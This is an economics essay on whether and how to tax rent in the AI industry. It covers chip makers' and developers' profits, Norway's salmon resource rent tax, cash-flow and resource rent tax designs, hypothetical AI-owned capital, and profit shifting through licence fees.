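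The normal return can explain only a little of Nvidia's $77.5 billion in operating income for the quarter. If shareholders require 10 percent a year, that income would be a normal return on an investment of about $3.1 trillion. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include its research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, and at that rate it would take 84 years to spend $3.1 trillion. Some of the rest is quasi-rent. Nvidia began in the 1990s as one of dozens of companies designing graphics chips, most of which have since disappeared, and its early investors could not have known which would survive. Still, it is hard to believe that they needed the prospect of profits this large to invest.

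Nordhaus's figures also suggest that chip makers are keeping an unusually large share of the gains from their chips. If $77.5 billion were the 7 percent that innovators typically keep at first, Nvidia's chips would have produced gains of more than $1 trillion in three months.

Rivals have good reason to compete for this profit. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells its chips to anyone. But a new design takes years, and many customers have written their software for Nvidia's products. According to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the next quarter. That could be an early sign of competition, but higher component costs would also reduce the margin.

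According to the same summary, Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia relies on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which produce nearly all advanced memory. When factory space is short, these suppliers can raise their prices and take part of the profit. In memory this has rarely lasted, because high prices lead to new factories and then a glut. In 2023 all three memory companies lost heavily on memory chips. A tax based on memory profits in a boom would therefore take much of the profit that covers losses in bad years.

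Data centres are closer to the textbook case of reproducible capital. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, puts the useful life of the most advanced processors at two to three years and that of the building around them at 15 to 30. Anyone with enough money can buy similar processors and rent them out, so competition should push the return down to normal. Owners can charge more while capacity is short, but the extra profit leads to more building.

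Electricity is a mixed case. Companies can build gas plants and solar farms, and utilities can extend the grid, but a new connection may take years. Until then, a site that already has a connection earns locational rent. Good hydropower sites stay scarce however much anyone invests. In both cases the rent may go to the landowner or the utility, and a tax on AI companies would miss it.

Model developers have large revenues but so far little profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a Fortune article based on a securities filing (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.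 The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes and has little bearing on rent. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic that quarter. Much of what its customers paid went to the owners of chips and data centres, perhaps including some of the rent from its models. But one quarter is weak evidence, because a developer's costs include training models that will earn money later. A company can report losses while it builds a very valuable position, and the investors who pay high prices for AI shares evidently expect this.

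Some of the rent goes to skilled employees, because few researchers have experience of training the largest models and companies compete fiercely to hire them. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A profit tax doesn't apply to this income because companies deduct salaries as a cost, but employees pay ordinary income tax on it.

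Whether a researcher's high pay is rent depends on what the researcher could earn elsewhere. Suppose a researcher earns $5 million and would otherwise teach at a university for $200,000. For the industry as a whole, $4.8 million of the salary is rent. But if a rival has offered $4.9 million, the employer has to pay nearly the full salary to keep the researcher, so for the employer it is an ordinary cost. The rent also may not last, because other people can acquire the same experience in a few years, and AI systems that take over more of the research may reduce its value sooner.

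Companies gain most from AI when their competitors are not yet using it. A law firm that halves the cost of reviewing contracts can keep the savings until other firms buy the same tool. Prices then fall and clients get the benefit. New competitors find it harder to enter industries with patents, scarce licences or customers who cannot easily switch. A drug company with a patent can use AI to cut its costs without lowering its price. The extra profit may well be rent, but it depends on the patent, and a levy on AI developers would not capture it.

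### Whether the rent will last

There are good reasons to expect lasting rent. Korinek and Lockwood think AI may concentrate markets and produce substantial monopoly profits. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. Customers also supply private data about what works, which rivals cannot copy the way they can copy public web pages. And a company that has reserved scarce chips for years ahead leaves fewer for newcomers, and hardly anyone could match commitments of $895 billion.

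High barriers to entry do not guarantee high rents, because companies may have to spend heavily to get past them. If several companies race for one dominant position, they may together spend as much as the position is worth. The winner would then look very profitable, even though the industry as a whole had no expected rent.

The main threat to developers comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed models. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month above running costs until a free rival catches up. With an eight-month lead, the developer gains $3 billion; with a four-month lead, it loses $1 billion. Either way, it then has to spend again on the next model. Profit that depends on such repeated spending is closer to quasi-rent than to income from land, which an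 owner can collect while doing nothing.

Wossnig repeats an estimate by the commentator Dave Friedman that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI developers usually charge, falls about 200-fold a year. Costs have fallen too, and rent depends on the gap between price and cost, so falling prices alone don't prove that profits are disappearing. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year despite cheaper competition, so many customers seem willing to pay for a model that is a few months ahead.

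Even if models were free, someone would still have to pay to run them, and cheaper models probably increase the demand for processors. Competition among developers could therefore move rent to chip makers without removing it. A large rent for developers is still mostly a forecast. On present evidence, the case for a large rent is strongest in chips, where it has lasted several years, though that is short compared with the life of an oil field.

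### Rent in a simulated economy

Wossnig simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods in which robots take over routine work and AI takes over cognitive work. The owner of the AI model charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added in the cognitive half of the economy. This produces a permanent rent of about 13 percent of national output. Competition pushes the return on robots and computing hardware down until no lasting surplus remains. A tax on robots therefore raises some revenue but misses the rent, which comes from intellectual property such as the trained model.

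This result follows largely from the assumptions. Wossnig added the markup because the model had no permanent surplus without it. The figure of a quarter draws on research that found American companies' markups over marginal cost rose from about 21 percent in 1980 to about 61 percent in 2016. Economists dispute those figures, and Wossnig calls the markup illustrative. So a government can't use the simulation to determine whether AI developers will earn rent.

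It is more useful for showing how much the rent depends on the market. If developers' pricing power grows as automation advances, the rent roughly doubles to a quarter of output. If AI producers also take over a growing share of the economy, it approaches half of output. If robots run on proprietary software with a markup of the same size, the total is again about a quarter. Enough competition from open-weight models and new developers eliminates the rent.

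In the last case, governments can choose between a tax, which collects the rent for the public, and competition, which removes it. In the simulation, competition returns the money partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital within the country, so labour's share of income hardly changes. The simulation is weakest in explaining how competition arises, because Wossnig sets its strength by hand. In a real economy, a rent of 13 percent of output would attract a great many competitors, but the fixed markup leaves out their response.

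### Norway's dispute over salmon

Norway has already argued at length about salmon farming, an industry that depends on both nature and skill. Farmers raise the fish in pens along the coast, under state permits that limit the weight of live fish they may hold. In 2018 the government appointed a commission, led by the economist Karen Helene Ulltveit-Moe, to consider how to tax them. Its report, Finansdepartementet's *Skattlegging av havbruksvirksomhet* (NOU 2019:18), was delivered in November 2019. A majority of the commission found that the industry earned resource rent and proposed a special 40 percent tax on it, which might raise 7 billion kroner a year.

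The fullest answer was *Rents and Rent Taxation in Norwegian Aquaculture*, by the economists Arnason and Bjørndal (2020), a preliminary report that the industry's association commissioned and published. According to the report, the commission attributed the rent to the world's limited number of good sites and to Norway's environmental limits on permits. The commission also relied on an estimate by Greaker and Lindholt, who subtracted the industry's costs, including a 4 percent return on capital, from the value of its output. The remainder averaged close to zero for about twenty years, up to the early 2000s, and later rose to more than 20 billion kroner in each of the last three years they studied.

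The value of the permits supported the same conclusion. Ulltveit-Moe and fellow professors argued that the farmers' rights were worth around 200 billion kroner but that the farmers had paid the state only 7 billion, newsinenglish.no reports. According to *NOU 2019*, a response from the financial industry association Finans Norge, the state had given away about 80 percent of the permitted capacity, sold nearly 17 percent at fixed prices and auctioned only 3 percent.

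The price of fish-farming permits is probably the commission's best evidence of rent. A buyer still has to pay for pens, feed, wages and capital, and knows that fish may die, so the price they will pay for the permit itself is a fair measure of the rent they expect. AI developers need no such permit, which leaves no market price for estimating their expected rent.

Arnason and Bjørndal reply that profits depend on management, technology, feed and transport as well as the site, and that farms differ widely in efficiency. Suppose the best operator could earn 10 million kroner a year at a site and the next best could earn 7 million. In an auction, the best operator would need to pay only slightly more than 7 million and would keep nearly 3 million as a reward for skill. They call this part "infra-marginal profit" and complain that the commission ignored it. Economists at BI Norwegian Business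 School supported the tax in principle but shared some of this concern. BI's *Høringssvar «NOU 2019:18 Skattlegging av havbruk»* (2020) insists that the extra tax should fall on resource rent and not on high returns from risk-taking or skill.

Arnason and Bjørndal also argue that the profits may be temporary. The sites were much the same in 2000 as in 2018, so they think something else must explain the rise. Salmon farming was a young industry with fast-improving technology, and high profits in such an industry normally attract new producers until those profits disappear. But the rent on Ricardo's best land rose when a growing population raised the price of corn, even though the land had not changed. Arnason and Bjørndal themselves report that environmental limits seem to have prevented the rapid growth in production that high profits usually cause, and high profits can last when such limits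 keep new producers out.

They accept that permit restrictions may cause much of the rent, but say it should then be called regulatory rather than natural. That weakens the claim that nature produced the money, but it makes less difference to a tax, because producers cannot expand beyond the limit in either case.

Greaker and Lindholt left out the value of the living fish and of the permits when they calculated the return on capital. The complaint about this is right for the fish, which tie up real money, so the farmers should get a normal return on them. It is wrong for the permits. If a permit brings in 10 kroner a year of rent, an investor who requires 10 percent will pay 100 kroner for it and earn only a normal return afterwards. Counting the 100 kroner as capital would make the rent disappear from the accounts, although the seller has collected it in advance. The buyer may have a fair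 complaint about a new tax, but the rent still existed. The same problem would arise if one AI company bought another at a high price and counted the price as a cost.

The two sides also disagreed about mobility. Arnason and Bjørndal point out that if companies can farm salmon profitably abroad, they will pay only for the extra profit that a Norwegian site offers. In its own response, *Høringssvar NOU Havbruksskatt* (2020), the association Sjømat Norge likewise accuses the commission of misjudging foreign competition. The government answered in a later consultation paper, *Høringsnotat grunnrenteskatt på havbruk*, that the sources of the rent stay in Norway, as oil fields do, so another company can take over the site if one leaves.

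The commission's proposal failed at first, but in 2023 parliament adopted a resource rent tax of 25 percent with a standard deduction of 70 million kroner (Fiskeridirektoratet, *Resource Rent Tax on Aquaculture*). In Fish Farmer's *Seafood industry says Budget will "do little for aquaculture"* (2026), the head of the industry association put the 2025 revenue at 1.57 billion kroner, though it is unclear whether he included a separate production tax. Scaling the commission's 7 billion down to the lower rate would give about 4.4 billion. The deduction, weaker profits and tax avoidance could each explain part of the gap.

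Politicians have since turned to the problem of how to price the fish. The tax covers only the stage at which fish are in the sea, and farmers who also process and export their salmon have no market price for a fish as it leaves the pen. A Price Council calculates one for them. WeAreAquaculture's *Salmon tax in Norway back at square one* reports that nearly all parties now agree that this arrangement does not work, and one member of parliament complained that companies had adapted to contribute as little as possible. A tax on one layer of the AI industry would need similar prices. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells the results, and it can largely decide what each part charges the next.

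## Designing a tax that falls only on the surplus

Even if officials could price everything one part of Google supplies to another, they would still have to decide how a levy should treat companies that fail. A neutral tax has to fall on expected rent, but a tax authority sees only actual results, and its attention goes to the profits of the companies that succeeded.

Suppose that ten ventures cost 100 each. Investors expect nine to fail completely and one to pay 1,500 a year later, but don't know which. Because all ten could fail, they require a return of 20 percent, compared with 4 percent on a government bond. The winner cost 100 and had to return 120, so it appears to earn a surplus of 1,380. But the ten together cost 1,000 and had to return 1,200, so the rent is only 300. The other 1,080 is quasi-rent, which covers the 120 that investors required on each of the nine failures.

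A 50 percent tax on the winner's apparent surplus, with no relief for the losing ventures, would raise 690. Investors would get back 810 after putting in 1,000, so they would fund none of the ventures. The highest rate that keeps the ventures worth funding as a group is 300 divided by 1,380, or about 22 percent, and at that rate the state takes the entire rent. Voters who see only the winner may find so low a limit hard to believe, since a company that has made fifteen times its money seems able to afford to pay half.

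### A state that shares the cost

One solution is for the state to bear losses at the same rate as it taxes gains. The idea is credited to the American economist E. Cary Brown, who published it in 1948. Under his cash-flow tax, a company pays tax on the money it receives minus the money it spends, and in a year when it spends more than it receives, the state pays the company. *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited* (Boadway, Sato and Tremblay, 2016) traces the large literature that followed.

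At a rate of 50 percent, the state pays 500 when the ten ventures start and collects 750 when the winner pays out. Investors put in the other 500 and receive the other 750. They require 600, so their surplus of 150 is half the rent.

The same reasoning works at any rate below 100 percent. Let I be the investment, R the expected receipts a year later, k the return that investors require and t the tax rate. Without a tax, the investors' gain above their required return is

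R − (1 + k)·I.

With the tax, they spend only (1 − t)·I and receive only (1 − t)·R, so the gain is

(1 − t)·R − (1 + k)·(1 − t)·I = (1 − t)·[R − (1 + k)·I].

The expression in square brackets is the gain without a tax. Multiplying it by a positive number makes it smaller but can't change its sign, so the tax doesn't change which projects are worth funding or which of two projects is better. At a tax rate of 90 percent, for example, investors in the ten ventures would put in 100, receive 150 and gain 30. At 100 percent they would put in and receive nothing, so they would have no reason to care how the ventures turned out.

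Boadway and Keen (2014), in *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources*, prove that for a company that operates for many years, the tax does not change how much it invests in finding a deposit, how fast it extracts the ore or when it closes the mine.

Under any tax that lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once, the state's position is close to that of a shareholder without a vote (Morrow, 2017, *Government as Investor*). In the example, the state ends up with 250 more than it paid out, but only 150 of that is rent. The other 100 is a normal return on the 500 that taxpayers put at risk and would have lost if all ten ventures had failed.

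The proof assumes that the refund and the tax have the same rate, t. Bond and Devereux (1995) show in *On the design of a neutral business tax under uncertainty* that a neutral tax must treat profits and losses symmetrically, and that investors must know the rate in advance and be able to rely on it. If the state refunded costs at 50 percent and then raised the rate to 70 percent when the winner appeared, investors would put in 500 and receive 450. A tax with higher rates for larger profits has the same problem, even if the law never changes. If small companies get refunds at 30 percent and the winner pays 60 percent, investors put in 700 and receive 600.

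The result is more complicated when owners dislike risk. After the 500 refund, investors could use the money they saved to back ten more ventures, if equally good ones exist. They would then have 1,000 of their own money at stake and expect 1,500 after tax, as they did before the tax. The economists Domar and Musgrave made this point in 1944. Boadway and colleagues find that a cash-flow tax can therefore lead cautious entrepreneurs to invest more, which usually benefits society if the state can bear the risk more easily than they can. But the tax is no longer strictly neutral, because it falls partly on the reward for taking risks.

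The practical difficulty is the size of the refunds. A few American data-centre operators were expected to invest $581 billion in 2026. A 50 percent cash-flow tax would have given them about $290 billion of relief on that investment, partly by cancelling tax on their other income and partly, perhaps, in cash. Few politicians would want to announce a levy on AI companies that began by giving them so much relief. Refunds also attract fraud, since a state that pays half of all research costs will receive claims for personal spending, such as holidays, presented as research.

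Governments have mostly avoided the problem by not refunding companies' losses. Boadway and colleagues note that a British committee led by the economist James Meade in 1978 and a US presidential panel in 2005 recommended cash-flow taxes but did not propose refunding the losses of companies that close. According to Boadway and Keen, Norway may be the only country that has fully refunded the cost of unsuccessful oil exploration.

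### The resource rent tax

In 1975 Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a resource rent tax that would never require the state to make payments to companies. A company's spending is recorded as a negative balance, which grows each year at a set threshold rate and shrinks as the company takes in receipts. The company pays nothing under the tax until the balance becomes positive, and then pays tax on whatever it earns above that.

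Suppose one company owns all ten ventures and the threshold is 20 percent. Its account starts at −1,000 and falls to −1,200 over the year. The winner's 1,500 brings it to +300, and a 50 percent tax takes 150. Investors get back 1,350, which is 150 more than they require, the same surplus as under the cash-flow tax.

If each of the ten ventures instead belongs to a separate company, the winner can deduct only its own 120, so it pays 690, and the nine losers have deductions they can never use. Ball and Bowers, writing when the tax was still a proposal in Australia, called it "a tax on successful risk-taking" that would discourage exploration in particular. They were right about this version of the tax, but the objection is much weaker when companies can use all their losses.

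As Lund recounts, later critics wanted companies to be able to deduct the cost of a failed project from the profits of a successful one. Garnaut and Clunies Ross knew of this problem but still preferred to tax each project separately, because they worried more that companies would overinvest if the threshold was too high. I expect separate taxation to do more harm in AI. A developer may abandon four expensive training runs before a fifth produces a model it can sell, and the cost of that model includes all five.

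Garnaut and Clunies Ross wanted the threshold to equal the return that companies require, but officials do not know that return, and it varies between projects. Suppose investors require 20 percent but officials set the threshold at 10 percent. If the ten ventures were expected to pay 1,210 instead of 1,500, they would be just worth funding before tax. The company would owe 50 percent of the 110 above the threshold, or 55, which would leave investors with 1,155 when they need 1,200.

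A threshold that is too high also causes waste, because it can make a poor investment worthwhile for a company. Suppose a company is certain to have enough profit to use its deductions, and can spend 100 on equipment that will bring in 100 a year later. Before tax this is a poor investment, because a bond would pay 104. With a 20 percent threshold and a 50 percent tax, the company pays 50 on the income but deducts 120 for the cost, which saves it 60. It ends up with 110, more than the bond would pay. Boadway and Keen report that the industry calls this kind of spending "gold-plating".

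Garnaut and Clunies Ross suggested using two or three thresholds, with a low rate of tax above the first and higher rates above the others. A mistake in setting any one threshold then does less harm, but the higher thresholds still encourage gold-plating.

Australia debated two designs in 2010. *Resource rent tax statement* (Quiggin, 2010) compares the country's existing petroleum tax, which took 40 percent of returns above about 11 percent, with a government plan to take 40 percent of returns above the bond rate and bear the same share of any shortfall. Suppose bonds pay 5 percent and a mine costs 1,000. If the mine pays 1,500 after a year, the owner owes 156 under the first design and 180 under the second. If it pays nothing, the owner gets no relief under the first and 420 under the second. Quiggin thought the second design more efficient, but noted that companies confident of high profits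 stood to lose from it and were very vocal. Owners whose mines will fail make a weak lobby because they seldom know in advance that they would benefit.

### Which interest rate to use

The state can avoid guessing what return investors require by guaranteeing what it owes them and paying interest at the government bond rate. Suppose it owes investors in the ten ventures 500 but pays a year late, with interest, whether or not any venture succeeds. That promise is as safe as a government bond. If bonds pay 4 percent, 520 next year is worth 500 today, and interest at 20 percent would compensate investors for a risk they are not taking.

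Investors now have to put up the full 1,000. A year later they have 750 from the winner after tax and 520 from the state, or 1,270 in total. They require 600 for the half that was at risk and 520 for the half that the state guaranteed, or 1,120 in total, so the gain is again 150.

This is why Bond and Devereux can design a neutral tax without knowing the return a company requires. Officials need only the bond rate, which anyone can look up. But the state must pay even if the company goes bankrupt, and investors must believe it will. If they fear that a later government will cancel the promise, the bond rate is too low. Boadway and Keen cite a later paper in which Bond and Devereux suggest adding enough interest to cover that risk.

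This probably matters more for an AI levy than for mining. Investors in a new model developer may require a much higher return than the owners of a data centre with a long lease, so no single threshold would suit both. A levy with guaranteed refunds can use the same interest rate for all investors.

### The allowance for corporate equity

An ordinary corporate tax lets companies deduct the interest they pay to lenders but not the return that shareholders require. In 1991 a group at Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies proposed an allowance for corporate equity, which also lets companies deduct a set rate of return on shareholders' money. The normal return then goes untaxed whether a company raises its funds from lenders or shareholders.

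The company deducts the cost of equipment over several years, as it does now, and also deducts interest on whatever it has not yet written off. Suppose a processor costs 100 and the interest rate is 4 percent. If the company writes off half the cost each year, it deducts 54 in the first year (50 plus 4 of interest) and 52 in the second (50 plus 2). If it writes off everything in the second year, it deducts 4 and then 104. Discounted at 4 percent, both sets of deductions are worth exactly 100 today.

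With the allowance, how quickly a company writes off an asset makes no difference to the value of its deductions. This is useful for AI, where companies and tax officials could argue over whether a processor lasts two years or six. The allowance can also spread deductions out so that the state rarely owes a refund, though it must still pay for unused deductions when a company closes.

A company that deducts the full price of a data centre at once should not also deduct interest on the loan, because the immediate deduction already provides relief for the cost of financing. Korinek and Lockwood point out that generous write-offs combined with interest deductions can already turn the corporate tax on new investment into a subsidy.

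The table applies each design to the ten ventures at a rate of 50 percent, assuming that one succeeds.

| Design | State pays at the start | State collects a year later, net | Investors' gain above their required return | Who bears the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the winner's surplus, no relief | 0 | 690 | −390 | Investors |
| Cash-flow tax | 500 | 750 | 150 | State pays half at once |
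| Resource rent tax, one company owns all ten | 0 | 150 | 150 | State bears half through lower tax on the winner |
| Resource rent tax, ten separate companies | 0 | 690 | −390 | Investors |
| Allowance for corporate equity, with refunds | 0 | 230 | 150 | State pays half a year later |

According to *Taxing Tech Rents*, every European country that adopted a full version of the allowance has since repealed it, including Belgium and Italy. Adding the allowance to an existing corporate tax reduces revenue, but a new levy that included it from the start would not. Still, investors who remember the repeals may hesitate to count on a deduction they will need in ten years.

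### Why imperfect refunds favour large companies

One of the ten ventures, taken alone, costs 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of paying 1,500, so its expected receipts are 150. In this example, the tax rate is 50 percent and the state pays no refunds.

A large AI company can deduct the 100 it invests in a venture from its other profits. This saves it 50 in tax, so only 50 of its own money is at stake. It expects 75 after tax and requires 60, so the venture is worth 15 to it. A new company has no other profits to deduct the 100 from, so its owners bear the full amount. They have a one-in-ten chance of keeping 810, or 81 on average. They require 120, so the venture falls 39 short.

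Under the levy, the same idea is worth pursuing inside a large company but not at a startup. A founder's best option would be to sell the idea to a large company, which would know that the founder had few alternatives. A levy meant to collect the profits of a concentrated industry could therefore make the industry more concentrated.

Exempting small companies doesn't solve this, because the winner in the example was small when investors decided to fund it but would lose the exemption once it became very profitable. Letting failed companies sell their unused losses would help more, but the buyers would again be large profitable companies, which would insist on a discount. The most direct remedy is for the state to pay the refund and audit claims strictly enough to keep out false ones.

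### The founders' unpaid work

Even a perfect refund covers only the costs a company records. Founders often work for little or no salary in the hope that their shares will become valuable. Suppose the founders of the ten ventures together give up 200 of take-home pay from other jobs. The rent is then 100, not 300, because the founders also have to recover that lost pay.

A cash-flow tax still treats the whole 300 as rent. At 50 percent it leaves 150, which does not cover the 200, so the founders stay in their jobs. The project goes ahead only if

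(1 − t)·300 ≥ 200,

which means that the rate can be at most one third. This is a long way from a tax that is neutral at any rate below 100 percent.

Kanniainen and Panteghini (2008) show in *Tax Neutrality* that a cash-flow tax and an allowance for corporate equity can both leave an established company's next investment unchanged and still affect whether someone starts a company. A potential founder compares starting a company with another career, and the comparison depends on the total tax on each.

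The tax on wages matters because it reduces what the founders give up. If the 200 is their salary before a 30 percent tax, they give up only 140, and the project remains worthwhile for them with a tax on its surplus of up to about 53 percent. Taxing wages and business income at the same rate, whatever it was, would reduce both by the same proportion and leave the founders' choice unchanged. Kanniainen and Panteghini conclude that equal rates are necessary for neutrality but may not be enough once founders can choose when to start. An AI levy of 60 or 70 percent would be far above the tax on most salaries.

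A government could let founders deduct a notional salary, but it would have to decide how much. A founder who left a job paying 200 could use that salary as evidence, but a student who never had a job would have no payslip to show. Founders would also have good reason to overstate the figure, since any income they relabelled as salary would escape the levy. In Poland, a low flat tax on business income gave people the opposite incentive, to relabel salary as business income. The Council on Economic Policies' *Entrepreneurship or Income Reclassification* finds that many highly skilled professionals seem merely to have switched from employment to self-employment, without creating businesses that employed others.

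Paying employees in shares raises a similar question. Suppose staff accept shares in the ten ventures instead of 200 in wages, and the shares in the winner turn out to be worth 300. If the company can deduct nothing because it paid no cash, the levy falls on the value of their work. If it can deduct 300, the extra 100 goes untaxed, although it is part of the surplus. In principle, the company should deduct the 200 the shares were worth when staff received them, but nobody knows what shares in a new company are worth, and a higher figure would reduce the company's levy.

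Research that a company pays for is easier to handle, because salaries and computing bills are ordinary costs that it can deduct when it pays them. The main rule is that one company's deduction should be another company's taxable income. If a developer deducts what it pays for chips and the levy does not cover the chip maker, the rent in the price of the chips goes untaxed by the levy. Likewise, a developer that buys a smaller rival should be able to deduct the price only if the seller pays the levy on it.

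The 33 percent limit on the rent tax depends entirely on the numbers in the example. If the founders' work were worth 20 instead of 200, the limit would be 93 percent. High rates are safest where most costs are purchases that officials can see, as in data centres, and riskiest where the main input is the unpaid work of a few people.

### The case for taxing more than rent

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the economists Gordon and Patel doubt that an AI levy is worth this much trouble. They accept that a tax on true windfalls would not discourage investment, but argue that it would be hard to collect and that the revenue may be years away. They would rather tax capital income better throughout the economy. Their options include raising rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and ending the US rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before the owner died.

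Gordon and Patel base much of their argument on projections by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner. US federal debt is now about 101 percent of national output, and official projections put it at 175 percent in 2056. In the most favourable AI scenario, it still reaches about 126 percent. AI lowers the projected debt most when it displaces workers and the gains go to owners of capital, even though only part of those gains is taxed. If the gains were taxed at ordinary rates, the debt would fall below its present level.

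With a general tax on capital income, officials need not decide which companies count as AI companies, which is a large advantage over a special levy. The tax would reach a law firm or drug maker that used AI to raise its profits. But it would also fall on the normal return, which discourages some worthwhile investments. A government could reduce this effect by exempting the normal return for every company, through an allowance or a cash-flow tax, and it could charge a higher rate on the rest.

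Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give other reasons for taxing AI specifically. Such taxes could discourage harmful activity, compensate the people it harms and pay for government oversight. They mention an Ohio utility that told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A data centre that earns no rent can still raise its neighbours' bills, and a rent tax would collect nothing from it. This is a good reason to charge for the harm separately, but it doesn't help determine how heavily to tax profits.

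### If AI systems owned the capital

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a much stranger economy, in which AI systems own all the capital. The systems spend part of what it produces on their own goals and reinvest the rest, and people consume only what the state collects in tax. Taxing only rent could leave people with almost nothing, and a consumption tax fails because it cannot reach the AI systems' spending. The state therefore has to tax capital itself, including the normal return, and decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow.

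Let G be what one unit of capital becomes after a year, once the AI systems have spent what they want, and let τ be the tax rate. If the capital stock is K, people consume τ·G·K this year, and next year's capital is (1 − τ)·G·K. Korinek and Lockwood measure well-being by the logarithm of consumption, so that a 10 percent increase is worth the same to rich and poor. They give each year's well-being β times the weight of the year before, where β is slightly less than 1. The part of total well-being that depends on the tax rate is then

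ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β·ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

The first term rises with the tax rate, because people get a larger share every year. The second falls, because the capital grows more slowly and the loss compounds. Their sum is greatest when

τ = 1 − β.

With a common estimate of β = 0.96, the best rate is 4 percent. This rate does not depend on G, so it is the same however productive the AI systems are.

That result depends on the logarithm. In a variant, Korinek and Lockwood assume that people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, and that G is 1.2. The best rate rises to about 11 percent, because people who will be much richer in the future have a good reason to take more now.

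These rates are much heavier than they appear, because the tax falls on the capital as well as the income from it. If the AI systems start with 1,000 and G is 1.2, they end the year with 1,200. A 4 percent tax takes 48, which is 24 percent of the 200 gain. An 11 percent tax takes 132, or 66 percent of the gain. The higher rate gives people far more at first, but capital then grows by about 7 percent a year instead of 15, so after about 14 years the lower rate gives them more.

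The result does not support a 4 percent tax on AI companies today, because their shareholders are people and pension funds, who will eventually spend much of the income. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption in such an economy. They suggest that something like their second economy could arise if ownership became so concentrated that a few people reinvested nearly everything. Even then, they would add a higher tax on any rent that officials could identify.

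The model also leaves out most of what makes such a tax difficult. It assumes that the AI systems do not change the share they spend in response to the tax, that the state can keep the same rate forever, and that capital cannot move elsewhere.

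## Reaching profits that can be moved abroad

Unlike an oil field, an AI developer's most valuable asset can be moved abroad. A developer can copy its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to another country in hours. It can transfer patents by contract, and it can often choose where to report its profits without moving anything. A rent tax may therefore collect almost nothing, even if it does not distort investment decisions.

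### How a licence fee empties the tax base

Suppose the British subsidiary of an AI developer sells services worth 100 a year. Its local costs, including a normal return, are 40, so a 50 percent rent tax on the remaining 60 would raise 30. But the group has placed the model with an affiliate in a country that does not tax profits, and the affiliate charges the subsidiary a licence fee of 58.

| | Without a licence fee | With a licence fee |
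|---|---|---|
| British sales | 100 | 100 |
| Local costs | 40 | 40 |
| Licence fee | 0 | 58 |
| Taxable rent | 60 | 2 |
| British rent tax at 50% | 30 | 1 |
| Affiliate's untaxed income | 0 | 58 |

The deduction is harmless if the same levy covers whoever receives the fee, but Britain cannot tax this affiliate. A high rate worsens the problem because each pound shifted saves 50 pence of rent tax.

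Tax authorities normally require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. That rule is hard to apply to a leading model, since developers rarely sell one outright, and it might not help much anyway, because the rent comes from the model and the model's owner is abroad. If the affiliate offered the British rights to the highest bidder, a company with the same costs would pay up to 60 for them, because it would still earn its normal return. A fee of 58 may therefore be no more than an unrelated company would pay.

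Some groups do not need the fee to keep profits out of Britain. According to Wossnig, European customers of a provider such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent, so there may be little British profit to begin with.

Britain could refuse the deduction for the licence fee, or charge a 50 percent withholding tax on the fee as it leaves the country. Either would bring the revenue back to 30. But tax treaties commonly limit withholding on licence fees to between a few percent and the mid-teens, and refusing the deduction would ignore the real cost of training the model.

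Suppose the group has worldwide sales of 1,000, running costs of 400 and training costs of 300. The true rent is 300. Britain has a tenth of the sales, so its share of the training cost is 30 and its share of the rent is also 30. A tax of 30 takes all of that rent. If every country did the same, the group would have no rent left, and at any rate above 50 percent it would lose money on the model. Britain should allow a deduction of 30 for the model, rather than 58 or zero, but to calculate it, officials would have to audit training costs, including those of failed models, in a country whose government may not want to help.

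### What different taxes collect in a simulation

Wossnig simulates an economy in which a foreign company owns the AI and charges a permanent markup. If we take this as a rough picture of Britain, the country loses a rent of about 13 percent of national output every year through a deductible licence fee. The table shows the results once automation is complete.

| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of the country's capital, % |
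|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69 |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 |
| 30% withholding on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 |
| Robot tax and AI revenue levy together | 5.2 | 48 |

Corporate tax collects nothing because the fee removes the rent and competition removes the other profits above the normal return. The levy and the withholding raise similar amounts from different bases. A 10 percent levy that raises 3.7 percent of output must have a base of about 37 percent of output, nearly three times the rent, so it mostly taxes the ordinary cost of supplying AI. The withholding taxes only the rent, but its 30 percent rate is well above what most treaties permit.

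The last column depends on what the owner does with the money. In these runs the owner can only buy British assets, so it ends up with most of Britain's capital. When Wossnig lets the owner take the whole rent home as goods, the owner ends up with no British capital, but British output is lower because less is invested there.

The levy still raises about 3.7 percent of output even if most of the computers move abroad. Wossnig admits that this follows from the levy's definition, since it taxes AI sold in the country wherever the servers are. The definition is still useful to a government because customers are much harder to move than servers.

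These results also assume at first that the owner does not react. When Wossnig lets the owner supply less AI as its after-tax rent falls, output under the levy and the withholding drops to about four fifths of its untaxed level. The lost output would be far larger than the revenue. The size of this response is illustrative, so a country should not plan around it, but it should recognize that raising the revenue in the table may reduce output.

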